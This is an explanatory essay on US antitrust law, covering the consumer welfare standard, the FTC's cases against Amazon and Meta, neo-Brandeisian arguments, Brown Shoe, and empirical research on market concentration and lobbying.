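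Khan became chair of the FTC in 2021, and two years later the agency and a group of states sued Amazon. Hovenkamp points out that the complaint did not include her charge of predatory pricing. He takes this as a sign that the facts did not support the charge, since agencies are usually careful about what they allege. But agencies also tend to leave out claims that precedent makes nearly impossible to win, so the omission is weak evidence about Amazon's past prices.

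The suit instead concerns high prices. When the FTC (2023) announced it, Khan said that Amazon was exploiting its monopoly power "to enrich itself while raising prices". The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) summary also lists claims that Amazon has worsened quality for shoppers, overcharged sellers and stifled innovation.

The main pricing theory concerns sellers who offer the same goods for less elsewhere. According to *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026), the FTC says that Amazon's contracts expressly prohibited such discounts until 2019. The FTC also says that since 2015 Amazon has searched other sites for lower prices and, when it found one, disqualified the seller's offer from the Buy Box, a critical route to sales on Amazon.

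Suppose a seller charges $20 for a lamp on Amazon and could charge $17 on another site that takes a smaller fee. If the seller would lose the Buy Box by offering the lower price, it may charge $20 on both. Shoppers on the other site then pay $3 more, and that site loses its best means of attracting customers from Amazon. The FTC and the states put the total cost to American consumers at more than $11 billion a year. Amazon says that its pricing rules protect customers' trust.

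A court can assess this claim under the consumer welfare standard. The difficult part is estimating what sellers would have charged if Amazon had not had these rules.

No court has yet decided whether the claim is true. In 2024, Judge John Chun dismissed some of the state claims but allowed the case to proceed. He will decide it without a jury. Fortune (2024) reported a trial date of October 2026, but the trial is now set for 29 March 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025). Rhodes reports that the two sides answered each other's final major pretrial requests on 25 November 2026, with replies due on 23 December. The March date is in dispute, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*, because a delay in a separate California trial could push back the others.

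### Quality and privacy when the price is zero

Many online services are free, so price is of very little use for detecting harm. Suppose a social media app is worth $10 a month to a user, but she loses $2 because of the personal data the company collects, leaving her a surplus of $8. If the company collects more data and her loss grows to $5, her surplus falls to $5. Price and output stay the same because she still pays nothing and keeps using the app as long as it is worth having.

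In principle the standard counts her loss, because surplus depends on quality, but the loss is hard to prove. The FTC tried to prove a similar loss in its case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. It claimed that Meta had a monopoly in "personal social networking" and had kept it by buying Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. Since the apps had always been free, the agency argued that Meta had raised their "quality-adjusted price" by making them worse.

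The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), written by Chief Judge James Boasberg, accepts this as a legitimate kind of harm but rejects the evidence for it. The FTC pointed out that Meta had steadily shown users more ads. Boasberg agreed that people dislike ads, but found that they dislike them only slightly. When Facebook removed all ads for a test group, those users spent just 7% more time on Facebook. In Europe, where Meta must offer paid ad-free versions, fewer than 0.01% of users had bought one. He also found that the ads had become more relevant and the apps had gained many features.

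The FTC then argued that users wanted to see more posts from friends. Users said so in surveys, but when Facebook tested feeds with 20% more or 20% less friend content, the time people spent on Facebook barely changed. Short recommended videos, by contrast, increased time on Instagram by almost 50%. Boasberg concluded that Meta was giving people what they wanted.

These experiments are much better than guesswork, but they mostly measure how long people use an app, which is an imperfect proxy for consumer surplus. A habit-forming feature can hold people's attention without making them any happier with how they spent their time, and users who know nothing about a company's data practices will not react when those practices get worse.

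Privacy problems in particular barely showed up in this evidence. Meta's surveys recorded their largest ever fall in user sentiment after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The district court acknowledged that the scandal had revealed real privacy problems. But it found that the surveys mainly tracked news coverage and the company's reputation, so it gave them little weight as a measure of quality.

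Comparing today's apps with older versions also cannot show what competition would have produced. Boasberg found it impossible to believe that people would prefer the Facebook of a decade ago. He accepted that the apps might still be worse than they would have been with more rivals, but wrote that direct proof of a shortfall against "some unknown counterfactual" is "elusive". The FTC first had to establish that Meta was a monopolist, which it could do indirectly by showing that Meta had a dominant share of a protected market.

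The FTC's case against Meta failed on market definition. To define a market, courts commonly ask whether a single owner of all the products in it would profit from raising their price by about 5%. Because the apps are free, Judge Boasberg asked whether such an owner would profit from making them about 5% worse. Nobody could test this directly, so he relied on what people did when they lost access to an app or had a reason to use it less. An economist working for Meta had paid people $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram. They switched disproportionately to TikTok and YouTube, as well as to Meta's other app and Snapchat. When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, Americans used Instagram 58% to 72% more than at the same time on earlier weekends.

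The FTC objected that such evidence can mislead. If a monopolist has already raised its price or lowered its quality, customers may turn to poor substitutes they would not otherwise consider. Lawyers call this the *Cellophane* fallacy. Boasberg answered in part that the danger arises only if the firm is a monopolist, which the FTC had not proved. This is circular, because the market definition was supposed to help settle that question. His better answers were that Facebook users who downloaded TikTok cut their time on Facebook by an estimated 17% to 26%, which removing a few advertisements would hardly have prevented, and that an outage removes an app completely, whatever its quality was before.

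With TikTok and YouTube included, Meta had about 30% of the time people spent in the market, far too little for a monopoly. Without YouTube it would have had 54%, which Boasberg also considered too low. He ruled for Meta without deciding whether the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp had harmed competition. He also held that the FTC had to prove that Meta has a monopoly now, since the statute it sued under covers only current and imminent violations.

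The FTC has appealed. In August 2026 Meta urged the appeals court not to revive the suit, stressing that friends' posts now make up less than 15% of Facebook's news feed and 5% of Instagram's (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). In October the FTC was still pressing the court to reinstate the suit (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

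Better measures of quality would capture most of the privacy losses that these tests miss. Researchers could ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up an app, or study how they choose after learning what data it collects. The consumer welfare standard would still miss some privacy losses. When someone uploads her address book, the app gets data about people who have never used it, and adding up its users' surplus leaves those people out.

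### Innovation

Restraints on innovation may do more harm than high prices, but courts seldom rule on them. Herbert Hovenkamp lists a few cases. In one, light bulb manufacturers agreed to suppress longer-lasting bulbs. In another, carmakers agreed to slow the development of technology to reduce emissions. In a third, Microsoft pressured the chipmaker Intel to stop work that threatened the dominance of Windows.

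The light bulb agreement shows that price and output can be badly misleading measures of consumer welfare. A household that needs 2,000 hours of light a year buys one bulb if bulbs last 2,000 hours, and two if they last 1,000. If the price per bulb is the same in both cases, the household with shorter-lasting bulbs spends twice as much for the same amount of light, but output also doubles, which would count as an improvement under a test that measures output in bulbs.

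Hovenkamp illustrates the stakes with the economist Robert Solow's estimate that, without technological change, the economy would have grown only about 12.5% as much as it did in the first half of the twentieth century. Solow attributed the rest of the growth to innovation, and later economists have disputed his figures more than his conclusion. It is therefore plausible that blocking an important invention does more economic harm than fixing a price. However, Solow's figure covers innovation as a whole, so a court cannot use it to determine how much innovation a particular merger or agreement would prevent.

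Hovenkamp attributes the shortage of cases to the fact that price is far easier to measure. Better evidence can help when firms have suppressed something that already exists, such as a longer-lasting bulb, because an engineer can describe what buyers missed. It helps much less when a merger ends a research project that might have failed. Nobody will ever have data on the missing product, so courts need a presumption about which conduct is dangerous. The consumer welfare standard can accommodate such a presumption, as it already does for price-fixing.

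The harm from the carmakers' agreement is harder to count under the consumer welfare standard, because cleaner exhausts mainly benefit the people who breathe the air, most of whom did not buy the cars. If buyers cared little about emissions and the agreement made cars cheaper, consumer surplus in the car market could even have risen. Courts would have to change the standard to count the pollution itself, or else leave it to environmental law.

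Restricting competition can also benefit people outside the market. Hovenkamp applies his argument to a suggested agreement among AI developers to slow their research. He accepts that the dangers of AI may be real, but he thinks a cartel of developers should not decide how to control them. A consumer welfare test would count what customers lose from slower progress. It was not designed to weigh any safety gained by everyone else, though whether the agreement is wise depends partly on that.

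### Workers and suppliers

Employers and other buyers can also have market power, called monopsony, which can lower wages or payments to suppliers. Suppose the only two sawmills in a remote valley merge, and the hourly wage falls from 20 to 17 and the number of workers from 100 to 80. The remaining workers together lose 240 an hour, and those who leave may lose as well. But the mills are too small to affect the world price at which they sell their timber, so timber buyers pay the same as before.

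A test that counts only consumer surplus misses the harm to workers from lower wages, however good the evidence. The trading-partner version of the consumer welfare standard counts this harm, and wages are about as easy to observe as prices.

American courts have accepted antitrust claims over suppressed pay. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld an order against the NCAA, which runs American college sports and had capped the education-related benefits, such as graduate scholarships and paid internships, that colleges could offer their athletes. The NCAA did not dispute that it had the power to hold down athletes' pay. It argued that the caps served consumers because fans value college sport for its amateur players. The lower courts found little evidence that the extra benefits would put fans off, and the Supreme Court agreed that most of the caps on them were unlawful.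 Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion still refers to a restraint's "capacity to reduce output and increase price", a phrase Hovenkamp quotes as an example of how courts describe their concerns.

In 2022, Judge Florence Pan blocked Penguin Random House, the largest American book publisher, from buying its rival Simon & Schuster for about $2.2 billion. The government argued that the merger would reduce authors' pay, and did not try to prove that readers would pay more. It focused on books for which publishers pay an advance of at least $250,000, almost half of which the merged company would have bought. Pan found that authors' advances would probably fall with one fewer major bidder, and this was enough to stop the deal.

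Companies still tend to answer complaints from other trading partners by citing the effects on shoppers. Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions* reports that in August 2026 the FTC and 22 states accused Amazon of secretly overcharging advertisers by more than $20 billion. Amazon (2026) replied that the complaint "cites no evidence of consumer price increases". It also said that advertisers had lost nothing, because the average cost of a click had stayed flat after inflation while more clicks led to sales. The suit alleges deception and is separate from the monopoly case. In an antitrust case under the trading-partner version of the standard, only Amazon's second argument would address the advertisers' claim.

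Courts can therefore address most harm to workers and suppliers under the existing standard, provided that plaintiffs bring the cases and judges look at the right market. Cases are harder when the same conduct hurts one group and helps another. If a merger takes 3 million a year from authors and saves readers 2 million, courts using the trading-partner version would count both effects, but would have no rule for deciding whether the gain can excuse the loss. In *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court refused to let a merger's benefits in one market make up for lost competition in another. Some outside parties in *Alston* urged the justices to apply the same principle to agreements like the NCAA's. The athletes had not made that argument, and the Court left the question open.

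## The neo-Brandeisian argument that corporate power is itself a harm

Neo-Brandeisians hold that a company can harm people simply by having too much control over them, even if it never uses that control to overcharge or underpay anyone. Better evidence about prices, quality or wages therefore could not settle this claim.

### From Brandeis to Khan and Wu

Louis Brandeis campaigned against the power of banks and industrial trusts before joining the Supreme Court in 1916, and a collection of his papers appeared in 1934 as *The Curse of Bigness*. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, reused the title in 2018 for a short book for general readers. In *The End of Antitrust History Revisited*, a review of Wu's book, Khan (2020) writes that both men worried that people who live among monopolies are subject to the whims of companies that do not answer to them. Brandeis thought this would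 damage people's character as well as their liberty. Wu adds that private forces and economic structure affect most people's sense of autonomy more than government does.

Several judges voiced similar fears. Justice John Marshall Harlan, who partly dissented in *Standard Oil*, recalled a general belief that the trusts threatened Americans with "another kind of slavery". Judge Learned Hand, ruling against the aluminium producer Alcoa in 1945, wrote that Congress had wanted to end great aggregations of capital because of "the helplessness of the individual before them". In a 1948 dissent, Justice William Douglas wrote that industrial power should be "scattered into many hands".

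Robert Pitofsky, a law professor who later chaired the FTC, stated the view more cautiously. In *The Political Content of Antitrust*, Pitofsky (1979) asked courts to consider three political values. He feared that concentrated economic power would breed antidemocratic pressure, and he wanted to limit how much a few people's private decisions control everyone's welfare. He also expected that if a handful of companies dominated the economy, the government would control them directly, so antitrust could prevent much heavier regulation.

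Pitofsky still thought economic concerns should come first, and in 1979 he found few results that required a political explanation. He also rejected some aims that people often associate with the movement today: shielding small firms from competition, guaranteeing dealers continued access to a supplier's products, and redistributing income.

*Market Structure and Political Law* (Teachout and Khan, 2014) describes large companies as a kind of government. It divides their political power into setting policy, regulating markets, taxing, and "dominance", which covers their other political effects. Amazon's treatment of its sellers, as the FTC describes it, fits this scheme fairly well. Taking the Buy Box away from a seller that charges less elsewhere resembles enforcing a regulation, and Amazon's fees resemble a tax. The comparison is limited because a seller can leave Amazon more easily than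 a citizen can leave a country.

By 2018 the movement had a name, and Khan wrote in *The New Brandeis Movement* that a growing number of Americans had concluded that the country had a monopoly problem. In her review of Wu's book, Khan explains that reformers use "antimonopoly" to mean controlling private concentrations of economic power, which does not always require more competition or smaller firms. Wu was already on President Biden's National Economic Council when Khan became FTC chair, as Project Syndicate's *Biden's Antitrust Revolutionaries* noted at the time.

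These writers differ in emphasis, but their shared argument has four premises:

1. Large companies have unaccountable control over other people.
2. Such control is a harm, even when people gain as consumers.
3. Market structure is a product of law, so the public can choose a different one.
4. Antitrust is a suitable instrument for limiting this control.

If all four are true, antitrust law should sometimes act against a company whose customers have nothing to complain about.

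### Do large companies have unaccountable control?

Size alone does not give a company such control. Competition from other food stores limits what a supermarket chain can charge, even though no voter or regulator supervises its prices. In an essay in Competition Policy International's *Hipster Antitrust* (2018), the law professor Daniel Crane therefore asks neo-Brandeisians whether they object to bigness or to market power. If they object to market power, the consumer welfare standard already deals with much of it.

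Neo-Brandeisians do not always distinguish market power from concentration. According to an article published by the American Bar Association, they treat market power as a by-product of concentration that needs no separate analysis. This is a weakness, because firms in a concentrated market sometimes compete hard.

Pitofsky replies that competition disciplines companies less as markets become concentrated, new firms find it harder to enter and takeovers become unlikely. That is true, but it describes market power, so he concedes much of Crane's point. Pitofsky's hypothetical case about energy companies is harder to answer. Several leading oil companies try to buy several leading coal companies, and none of them would ever have entered the other industry. The purchases would not increase anyone's share of either market, but far fewer people would decide whether the country develops alternatives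 to oil, and the oil companies might well prefer to develop them slowly.

Some companies have a kind of control that isn't apparent from their size or market share. The neo-Brandeisian premise is plausible for these companies but not for every big company, so enforcers would need a way to tell them apart.

### Is control a harm when consumers gain?

Suppose a manufacturer can cut off any of its 500 dealers with a month's notice but never does so. Because it is efficient, shoppers pay $5 million less a year than they would if many small manufacturers supplied the dealers. Under a test that counts only consumer surplus, this is a gain. A neo-Brandeisian would also count the position of the dealers, who must consider the risk of being cut off before they complain about the manufacturer or stock a rival's goods. Political theorists call this domination because the manufacturer can interfere with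 the dealers unchecked, whether or not it ever does.

Trade-offs between consumers and other interests are hard to resolve, and Crane asks what principle should govern them. Herbert Hovenkamp argues in *The Monopoly Problem* that workers lose along with shoppers when prices rise, because lower output means fewer jobs. The public seems less troubled by big business than neo-Brandeisians are. Hovenkamp's *Brown Shoe Merger Policy and the Glorification of Waste* (2023) cites a 2023 Gallup poll in which 63% of Americans rated big business's effect on people's lives as neutral or positive.

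Some neo-Brandeisians answer that the conflict rarely arises. A comparison of the rival schools published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking lists, among the movement's premises, the belief that few or no mergers produce significant savings. Khan cites the economist John Kwoka's review of 53 mergers and similar deals, more than three quarters of which raised prices without offsetting benefits. These findings are a good reason to doubt companies' promises, but they don't show that control is a harm in itself, since they concern price increases, which the consumer welfare standard also condemns.

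A better reply is that people already accept less efficient government to keep power dispersed. Separate branches make government slower and probably more expensive, yet few citizens would merge the legislature with the courts to save money. Wu compares antitrust to these constitutional checks and balances. The analogy makes it reasonable to pay something for the dealers' independence, but a judge cannot use it to decide whether $5 million a year is too much.

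Even the movement's forerunners limited what they would sacrifice to curb corporate power. Hand accepted that a company could keep a monopoly it had won purely through superior skill. Pitofsky thought the law would allow such a monopoly if the only alternative were government intervention.

### Is market structure a legal choice?

Companies depend on law for their existence. Governments grant corporate charters, enforce contracts and issue patents that exclude competitors. *The Twilight of the Technocrats’ Monopoly on Antitrust?*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, concludes that nobody can insulate antitrust from politics, so the questions are what its political content should be and who decides it.

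Technology also shapes markets, however, and breaking up an aircraft manufacturer would not make small aircraft factories cheap to run. This objection would defeat the neo-Brandeisian argument if it required every industry to consist of small firms, but Khan does not want that. She warns against treating competition and decentralization as ends in themselves, when they are means of checking private domination. In a natural monopoly, where one firm can supply the market more cheaply than several could, public utility rules can preserve the savings while preventing the owner from exploiting its position. In other markets, she would allow workers or small businesses to coordinate when bargaining with stronger parties.

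In this modest form the premise is hard to deny, but it supports no particular policy, because a legislature could choose either Brandeis's economy or Bork's. Accepting the premise mainly means that defenders of the present structure can no longer argue that the structure is natural.

### Is antitrust the right instrument?

Antitrust has been a political project from the start. Senator John Sherman told his colleagues that they must heed the voters' appeal or "be ready for the socialist, the communist, and the nihilist". Pitofsky imagines a wealthy family that buys the leading newspaper in each of the twenty largest American cities. Because the papers serve different cities, the purchases might not affect the price of any of them. He suggests that Congress might pass a special law to prevent this, but if the bill stalled in committee, he would want the Sherman Act to be flexible enough to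 block the purchases. A critic could answer that judges would then be making a choice Congress had failed to make.

Erik Hovenkamp (2026) would leave such concerns to campaign finance law and similar rules. He also doubts that breaking up companies would reduce their influence, because firms have a constitutional right to pool their political advocacy and even small ones can do so through trade associations. Pitofsky anticipated this objection and expected political alliances with many members to be hard to organize, as large cartels are, though he admitted that hardly any data existed either way. Economists have since studied lobbying more closely.

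Erik Hovenkamp's objection covers only power over politics. Campaign finance law would not help a dealer who fears losing a supplier. Labour law, franchise law or utility regulation might, and Khan also wants tools beyond antitrust, so this part of the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Andreas Mundt, the head of Germany's competition authority, took a position between the two camps in an interview in the Competition Policy International collection. He said competition helps to prevent "the concentration of too much power in the hands of a few", but left goals such as social justice to taxes and legislation.

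### *Brown Shoe*

In *Brown Shoe Co. v. United States* (1962), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted higher prices in exchange for dispersed power. Brown made about 4% of the country's shoes and owned or controlled more than 1,230 outlets. In 1956 it merged with Kinney, which made 0.5% of the country's shoes and sold about 1.6% of them through its chain of family shoe stores. The industry was far from concentrated. The four largest manufacturers made about 23% of the nation's shoes, and hundreds of others competed with them.

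Chief Justice Earl Warren's opinion emphasizes where the industry was heading. Congress had strengthened the merger law in 1950 because it feared a "rising tide of economic concentration" and wanted to stop it early. As Khan notes, both of the bill's chief sponsors warned that concentration could end in totalitarian government. In the shoe trade, large manufacturers were buying up shops and filling them with their own products. After Brown bought the Wohl chain in 1951, its share of Wohl's purchases rose from 12.8% to 32.6% in four years. Other manufacturers therefore had fewer shops to sell to, and the number of independent shoemakers fell by about 10% between 1947 and 1954.

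Brown also had power over shops it did not own. Its 1,230 outlets included more than 570 independent stores that had agreed not to carry competing lines in return for its help. The owners had invested their own money, but Brown could end the agreements on 30 days' notice. Neo-Brandeisians would consider this power a harm in its own right. The Supreme Court considered it only to decide which shops to count toward Brown's share of retail sales.

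The Court measured those shares city by city. Brown and Kinney together sold more than 20% of women's shoes in 32 cities and more than 57% in Dodge City, Kansas. In 118 cities they had over 5% of sales of men's, women's or children's shoes. Warren thought even 5% mattered in such a fragmented trade, because if the Court allowed this merger, it might have to allow similar ones by Brown's competitors until only a few firms were left.

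Warren acknowledged that consumers benefit when a chain that makes its own shoes can sell them for less than an independent shop can. He wrote that the law protects "competition, not competitors", and that harm to small shops does not by itself make a chain's expansion unlawful. But he also held that Congress had decided "in favor of decentralization", accepting higher costs and prices for the sake of small local businesses. The Court upheld the order that Brown give up Kinney.

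Herbert Hovenkamp calls *Brown Shoe* "a poster child for the age of waste". In his account, the Court condemned the merger because it led to lower prices and better shoes, which smaller rivals could not match. Oddly, the government argued that the merger would make Brown more efficient, and Brown's lawyer denied it.

Later decisions support his criticism. In 1962 the FTC condemned a dairy's purchase of an ice cream maker partly because the dairy could now offer a full line of products, although two larger dairies already offered one. In 1969 a federal appeals court objected to a merger that would have created the only company able to design, produce and install a complete steel mill, sparing buyers the need to coordinate two suppliers. These rulings protected rivals from competition without obviously making anyone freer. The Supreme Court eventually changed course, and in *Cargill* (1986)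 it said that condemning a merger because its low prices hurt rivals would be "inimical" to the purpose of antitrust.

Hovenkamp's summary of *Brown Shoe* is too simple. The Court considered several factors besides lower prices, and it found that linking Brown's factories to Kinney's shops had no countervailing benefits. The sales figures appended to the opinion suggest a more conventional objection to part of the deal. In nine of the listed cities, the two companies together sold more than 30% of women's shoes. In Dodge City, where Kinney had 23.3% and Brown 34.4%, the merger raised the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by 2 × 23.3 × 34.4, or about 1,600 points. A court applying the consumer welfare standard might have asked the companies to sell shops in those cities, unless new shoe shops could open easily. It would have had much less reason to object where their combined share was barely above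 5%, and it would never have counted lower prices against the merger.

Officials sympathetic to the movement have nonetheless relied on the case. The draft merger guidelines that the FTC and Justice Department published in 2023, while Khan chaired the FTC, cited *Brown Shoe* twice as often as any other decision. Herbert Hovenkamp (2024), in *The 2023 Merger Guidelines*, praises the final version as a vast improvement but still thinks it relies too heavily on the case.

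### What a plaintiff would have to prove

In his essay in the *Hipster Antitrust* collection, Wu proposes replacing consumer welfare with the "protection of competition". A court would ask whether the defendant's conduct is merely part of the competitive process or is meant to "suppress or even destroy competition", a phrase from a 1918 opinion by Brandeis. Wu compares judges to referees, who can call fouls without calculating how much the fans enjoy the game.

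He says enforcers should ask five questions: who is complaining; whether the accused firm is a newcomer or an entrenched monopolist with enough market power to affect competition; what the firm did and how it justifies its conduct; whether there is evidence of distortion, such as the exclusion of rivals; and whether the case affects political values. Harm to consumers can count as evidence, but the plaintiff need not prove it.

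Under Wu's test, the FTC might win its case against Amazon by proving that the company punished sellers for offering discounts elsewhere, without estimating what shoppers would otherwise have paid. Its case against Meta would probably still fail, because the judge found that Meta lacked a monopoly, and market power is also part of Wu's test. The test also requires a way to distinguish fair competition from unfair competition. Wu defines fair competition as offering a better or cheaper product, so his test still depends on price and quality, though at an earlier stage of the analysis.

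Maurice Stucke and Marshall Steinbaum propose an "effective competition" standard, which Khan describes as a way to reorient antitrust towards dispersing concentrated private power. Under a standard with that aim, a plaintiff would presumably have to show that a merger or practice leaves power in fewer hands. Such a requirement follows from the idea that control is itself a harm more directly than Wu's test does, but it requires a measure of power other than price.

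A cap on company size would be the easiest rule to apply. If no company worth more than, say, $100 billion could buy another, a plaintiff would only have to prove the buyer's value. But a cap would be a poor proxy for control. Herbert Hovenkamp objects in *The Slogans and Goals of Antitrust Law* that it targets absolute size instead of market share, even though firms that do not dominate their markets could not keep prices very high. A cap would also miss small firms that control a local market, such as the only pharmacy in a remote town.

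Bright-line rules based on market share avoid that problem. The best-known precedent is *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), in which the merged bank would have had at least 30% of its market and the two largest banks' combined share would have risen from 44% to 59%. Herbert Hovenkamp (2026) explains in *Merger Law* that the Court presumed a merger unlawful if it creates a firm with an undue market share and significantly increases concentration. Three of the four economists the Court cited wanted to stop mergers that created a firm with a 20% share, and the fourth suggested 25%. Unlike a true bright-line rule, the presumption lets companies try to show that their merger is harmless, and Hovenkamp and Shapiro defend it partly for that reason.

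The table shows how each proposal would apply to Brown's merger with Kinney and to the hypothetical firm that grew to supply a whole market without buying or excluding a rival.

| Proposal | What the plaintiff must prove | Brown and Kinney | The firm that grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer welfare | Buyers or other trading partners are, or probably will be, worse off | Depends on likely prices and quality in each market | Lawful |
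| Protection of competition (Wu) | A firm with enough market power suppressed competition | Depends on whether filling Kinney's shops with Brown's shoes counts as suppression | Lawful |
| Effective competition (Stucke and Steinbaum) | Probably that power is in fewer hands | Probably unlawful | Unclear, since nobody merged |
| Cap on the size of buyers | The buyer's size | Depends on the cap | Lawful |
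| Bright line at a 30% share | The merged firm's share in a market | Unlawful in at least nine cities | Lawful |

Most of these proposals would not affect a firm that became a monopoly through its own growth, although it has as much control over its customers as a monopoly created by merger. To reach such a firm, Congress would need to authorize break-ups without proof of wrongdoing or regulate the firm as a utility. In the early 1970s, Congress considered the Industrial Reorganization Act of 1973 and other bills to break up concentrated industries, but did not pass them.

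People can also support a bright line without believing that power is itself a harm. Justice William Brennan wrote in *Philadelphia National Bank* that a competitive market must serve consumers well, in addition to allowing small competitors to flourish. Herbert Hovenkamp's *Antimonopoly Antitrust Metrics* uses this passage against the neo-Brandeisian movement. Someone who cares only about prices could support a 30% limit as an easy way to prevent most harmful mergers. A neo-Brandeisian might support the same limit, and the two would disagree only about mergers that exceed it but lower prices.

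Khan wants agencies to write more of these rules because courts develop the law slowly, through individual cases. But more agency rulemaking would also concentrate power in the government. Crane's last question to the movement is whether bigness is a curse only in industry. The question is more pressing now that the president can remove FTC commissioners at will.

### Conservative relatives

Some conservatives share the fear of private power. George Stigler, later a leader of the Chicago School, was one of the economists who recommended the 20% limit. FTC commissioner Mark Meador made a right-wing case for enforcement in *Antitrust Policy for the Conservative* (2025). In his 2026 speech, which draws on that paper, Meador says antitrust law aims at "identifying and curbing accumulations and abuses of economic power". He has also argued, much as Pitofsky did, that proper enforcement can prevent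 the need for regulation.

Meador does not accept that control is a harm when everyone who deals with a company gains. He has no objection to a firm that becomes dominant through better products or lower prices. He differs from the Chicago School mainly over which kind of mistake to guard against. Easterbrook preferred to err towards leniency. Meador argues in the 2025 paper that an approach faithful to Congress should give more weight to the risk of letting harmful conduct continue than to the risk of stopping harmless conduct.

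## Does market concentration produce political influence?

When Pitofsky warned in 1979 that concentrated economic power would breed antidemocratic pressure, he had hardly any data to test the idea. Researchers have since collected a good deal. They study political influence, meaning a firm's or industry's ability to change laws, rules or their enforcement in its favour. They usually measure it by lobbying spending, though lobbying is only one way to gain influence. Mergers seem to raise this spending, but concentrated industries as a group don't lobby more than others.

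### Why fewer firms might lobby more

A company with market power earns profits that competition would otherwise erode. It therefore has more to lose from a law that lets rivals in, and more money to spend on blocking it. If it succeeds, it keeps earning the profits that paid for the lobbying. The economist Luigi Zingales calls this loop the "Medici vicious circle", after the dynasty that controlled Florence. *Market Competition and Political Influence* (Callander, Foarta and Sugaya, 2022) presents a model in which a policymaker keeps the loop going by shielding the leading firm from competition, which also slows innovation. There is some evidence that political influence increases market power. *Political Activism and Market Power* (Ferracuti, Michaely and Wellman, 2025) found that politically active firms gain market power when government policy is especially uncertain, and that the gain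 lasts.

Another reason to expect concentration to produce political influence is the collective action problem, which the economist Mancur Olson analysed in 1965. A tariff on imports helps every domestic producer, including those that did nothing to obtain it, so each would rather let the others pay for the lobbying. A few firms can coordinate more easily than many, and Tim Wu relies on this to argue that concentration corrupts politics.

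A simplified case of the model in *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) separates the two effects. Demand for an industry's product is P = 10 + R − Q, where R represents government help, such as a tax on competing imports. Each unit costs 1 to make. Suppose a lobbying campaign would raise R from 0 to 1.

If two rivals each choose their output given the other's, each earns (9 + R)²/9. If they merge, the resulting monopoly earns (9 + R)²/4.

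| | Profit when R = 0 | Profit when R = 1 | Gain from the regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two rivals | 9.00 | 11.11 | 2.11 |
| Both rivals together | 18.00 | 22.22 | 4.22 |
| Merged monopolist | 20.25 | 25.00 | 4.75 |

If the campaign costs 3, neither rival will pay for it alone, although it is worth 4.22 to the two of them combined. A merger solves this collective action problem. If the campaign costs 4.50, even rivals that cooperate perfectly in politics will turn it down, because they lose part of the benefit by competing for customers, which Cowgill and his co-authors call "rent dissipation". The merged firm keeps more of the benefit, so it will pay for the campaign.

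These gains are the most that firms would be willing to pay. The full model adds a policymaker who decides how much regulation to supply and must be compensated for departing from the best policy. Suppose the required compensation is 2.5 × R². The merged firm then obtains R = 1 and pays 2.50, while the two rivals obtain R = 0.88 and pay a combined 1.93. In the model, rivals coordinate their lobbying without difficulty, so the whole difference comes from rent dissipation.

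In the example, consumers lose first when the merger raises the price from 4 to 5.50, and again when the regulation raises it to 6. In a summary of their paper, Cowgill and colleagues argue that anyone who ignores the second loss underestimates how much concentration harms consumers. At least in principle, part of the harm from political influence therefore falls within the consumer welfare standard, although a court would have to predict both the lobbying and the legislature's response.

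Mergers can also reduce lobbying. If a market leader wants a rule that its main challenger opposes, both spend money lobbying over it, and a merger between them ends the dispute. Theory alone cannot determine which effect is larger.

### Lobbying before and after mergers

Cowgill and colleagues tracked the federal lobbying of American companies, most of them publicly traded, from 1999 to 2017. A merged company may outspend each of its predecessors simply because it is bigger. To avoid counting this as an increase, the researchers grouped companies that would eventually merge and added up their spending from the start of the period. If one company spends $200,000 every half-year and another spends $300,000, their merger raises lobbying only if the merged company spends more than $500,000 every half-year. The researchers also adjusted for each group's revenue.

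An event study followed each group over time, allowing for trends in its industry and for election cycles. It found that the average merger added about $70,000 of lobbying per half-year. However, companies might merge just when they have new reasons to lobby, so a second method used the fact that mergers come in waves. A wave in one industry makes a merger more likely for companies that already earn much of their revenue there, whatever their own political plans. This method gave an increase of about $140,000 to $180,000. Across both methods, lobbying rose by roughly 15% to 35%.

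The increase persisted, and it was larger when the merging companies were big or came from the same industry. Mergers also led companies to start lobbying. The chance that a company had set up its own lobbying operation rose by 1.5 percentage points in the event study and by about 7 points in the other analysis. Only 8% of companies lobbied at all when the data began. Trade associations also spent about $150,000 to $210,000 more per half-year for each merger in their industry. The evidence on campaign contributions was weaker.

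Some other cause could still explain part of this. A new technology, for example, might both set off a wave of mergers and attract regulators' attention. But the researchers found little support for two other explanations. If companies were lobbying mainly to get a merger approved, lobbying should have risen in the six months before the deal, but it barely did. Companies also didn't talk more about political risk on investor calls after merging, which suggests that they were not simply defending themselves against hostile politicians.

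A study of car dealers tests the collective action problem more directly. Dealers care a great deal about state law, which in many states requires a carmaker that wants to open a new dealership to prove that it won't take sales from an existing one. State laws also typically stop carmakers from selling directly to drivers, a ban that Tesla has fought. *Consolidation and Political Influence in the Auto Retail Industry* (Moshary and Slattery, 2024) uses lobbying records from 27 states to compare spending before and after large mergers between dealers. The industry's lobbying spending rose by 55% to 70%, or $135,000 to $175,000 a year in the average state.

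Moshary and Slattery then looked at mergers across state borders. Dealers on opposite sides of a border may compete for the same drivers but lobby different legislatures, so a merger can give them market power without giving the new company a bigger stake in either state's laws. If mergers raise lobbying by reducing free-riding, these mergers should have little effect, and Moshary and Slattery found no increase in lobbying after them. But lobbying rose by 86% in the states where dealers' local markets fit most neatly inside the border. A general boom in car sales or a friendlier political climate would not easily produce this pattern, so it is the best evidence so far that concentration itself leads to more lobbying.

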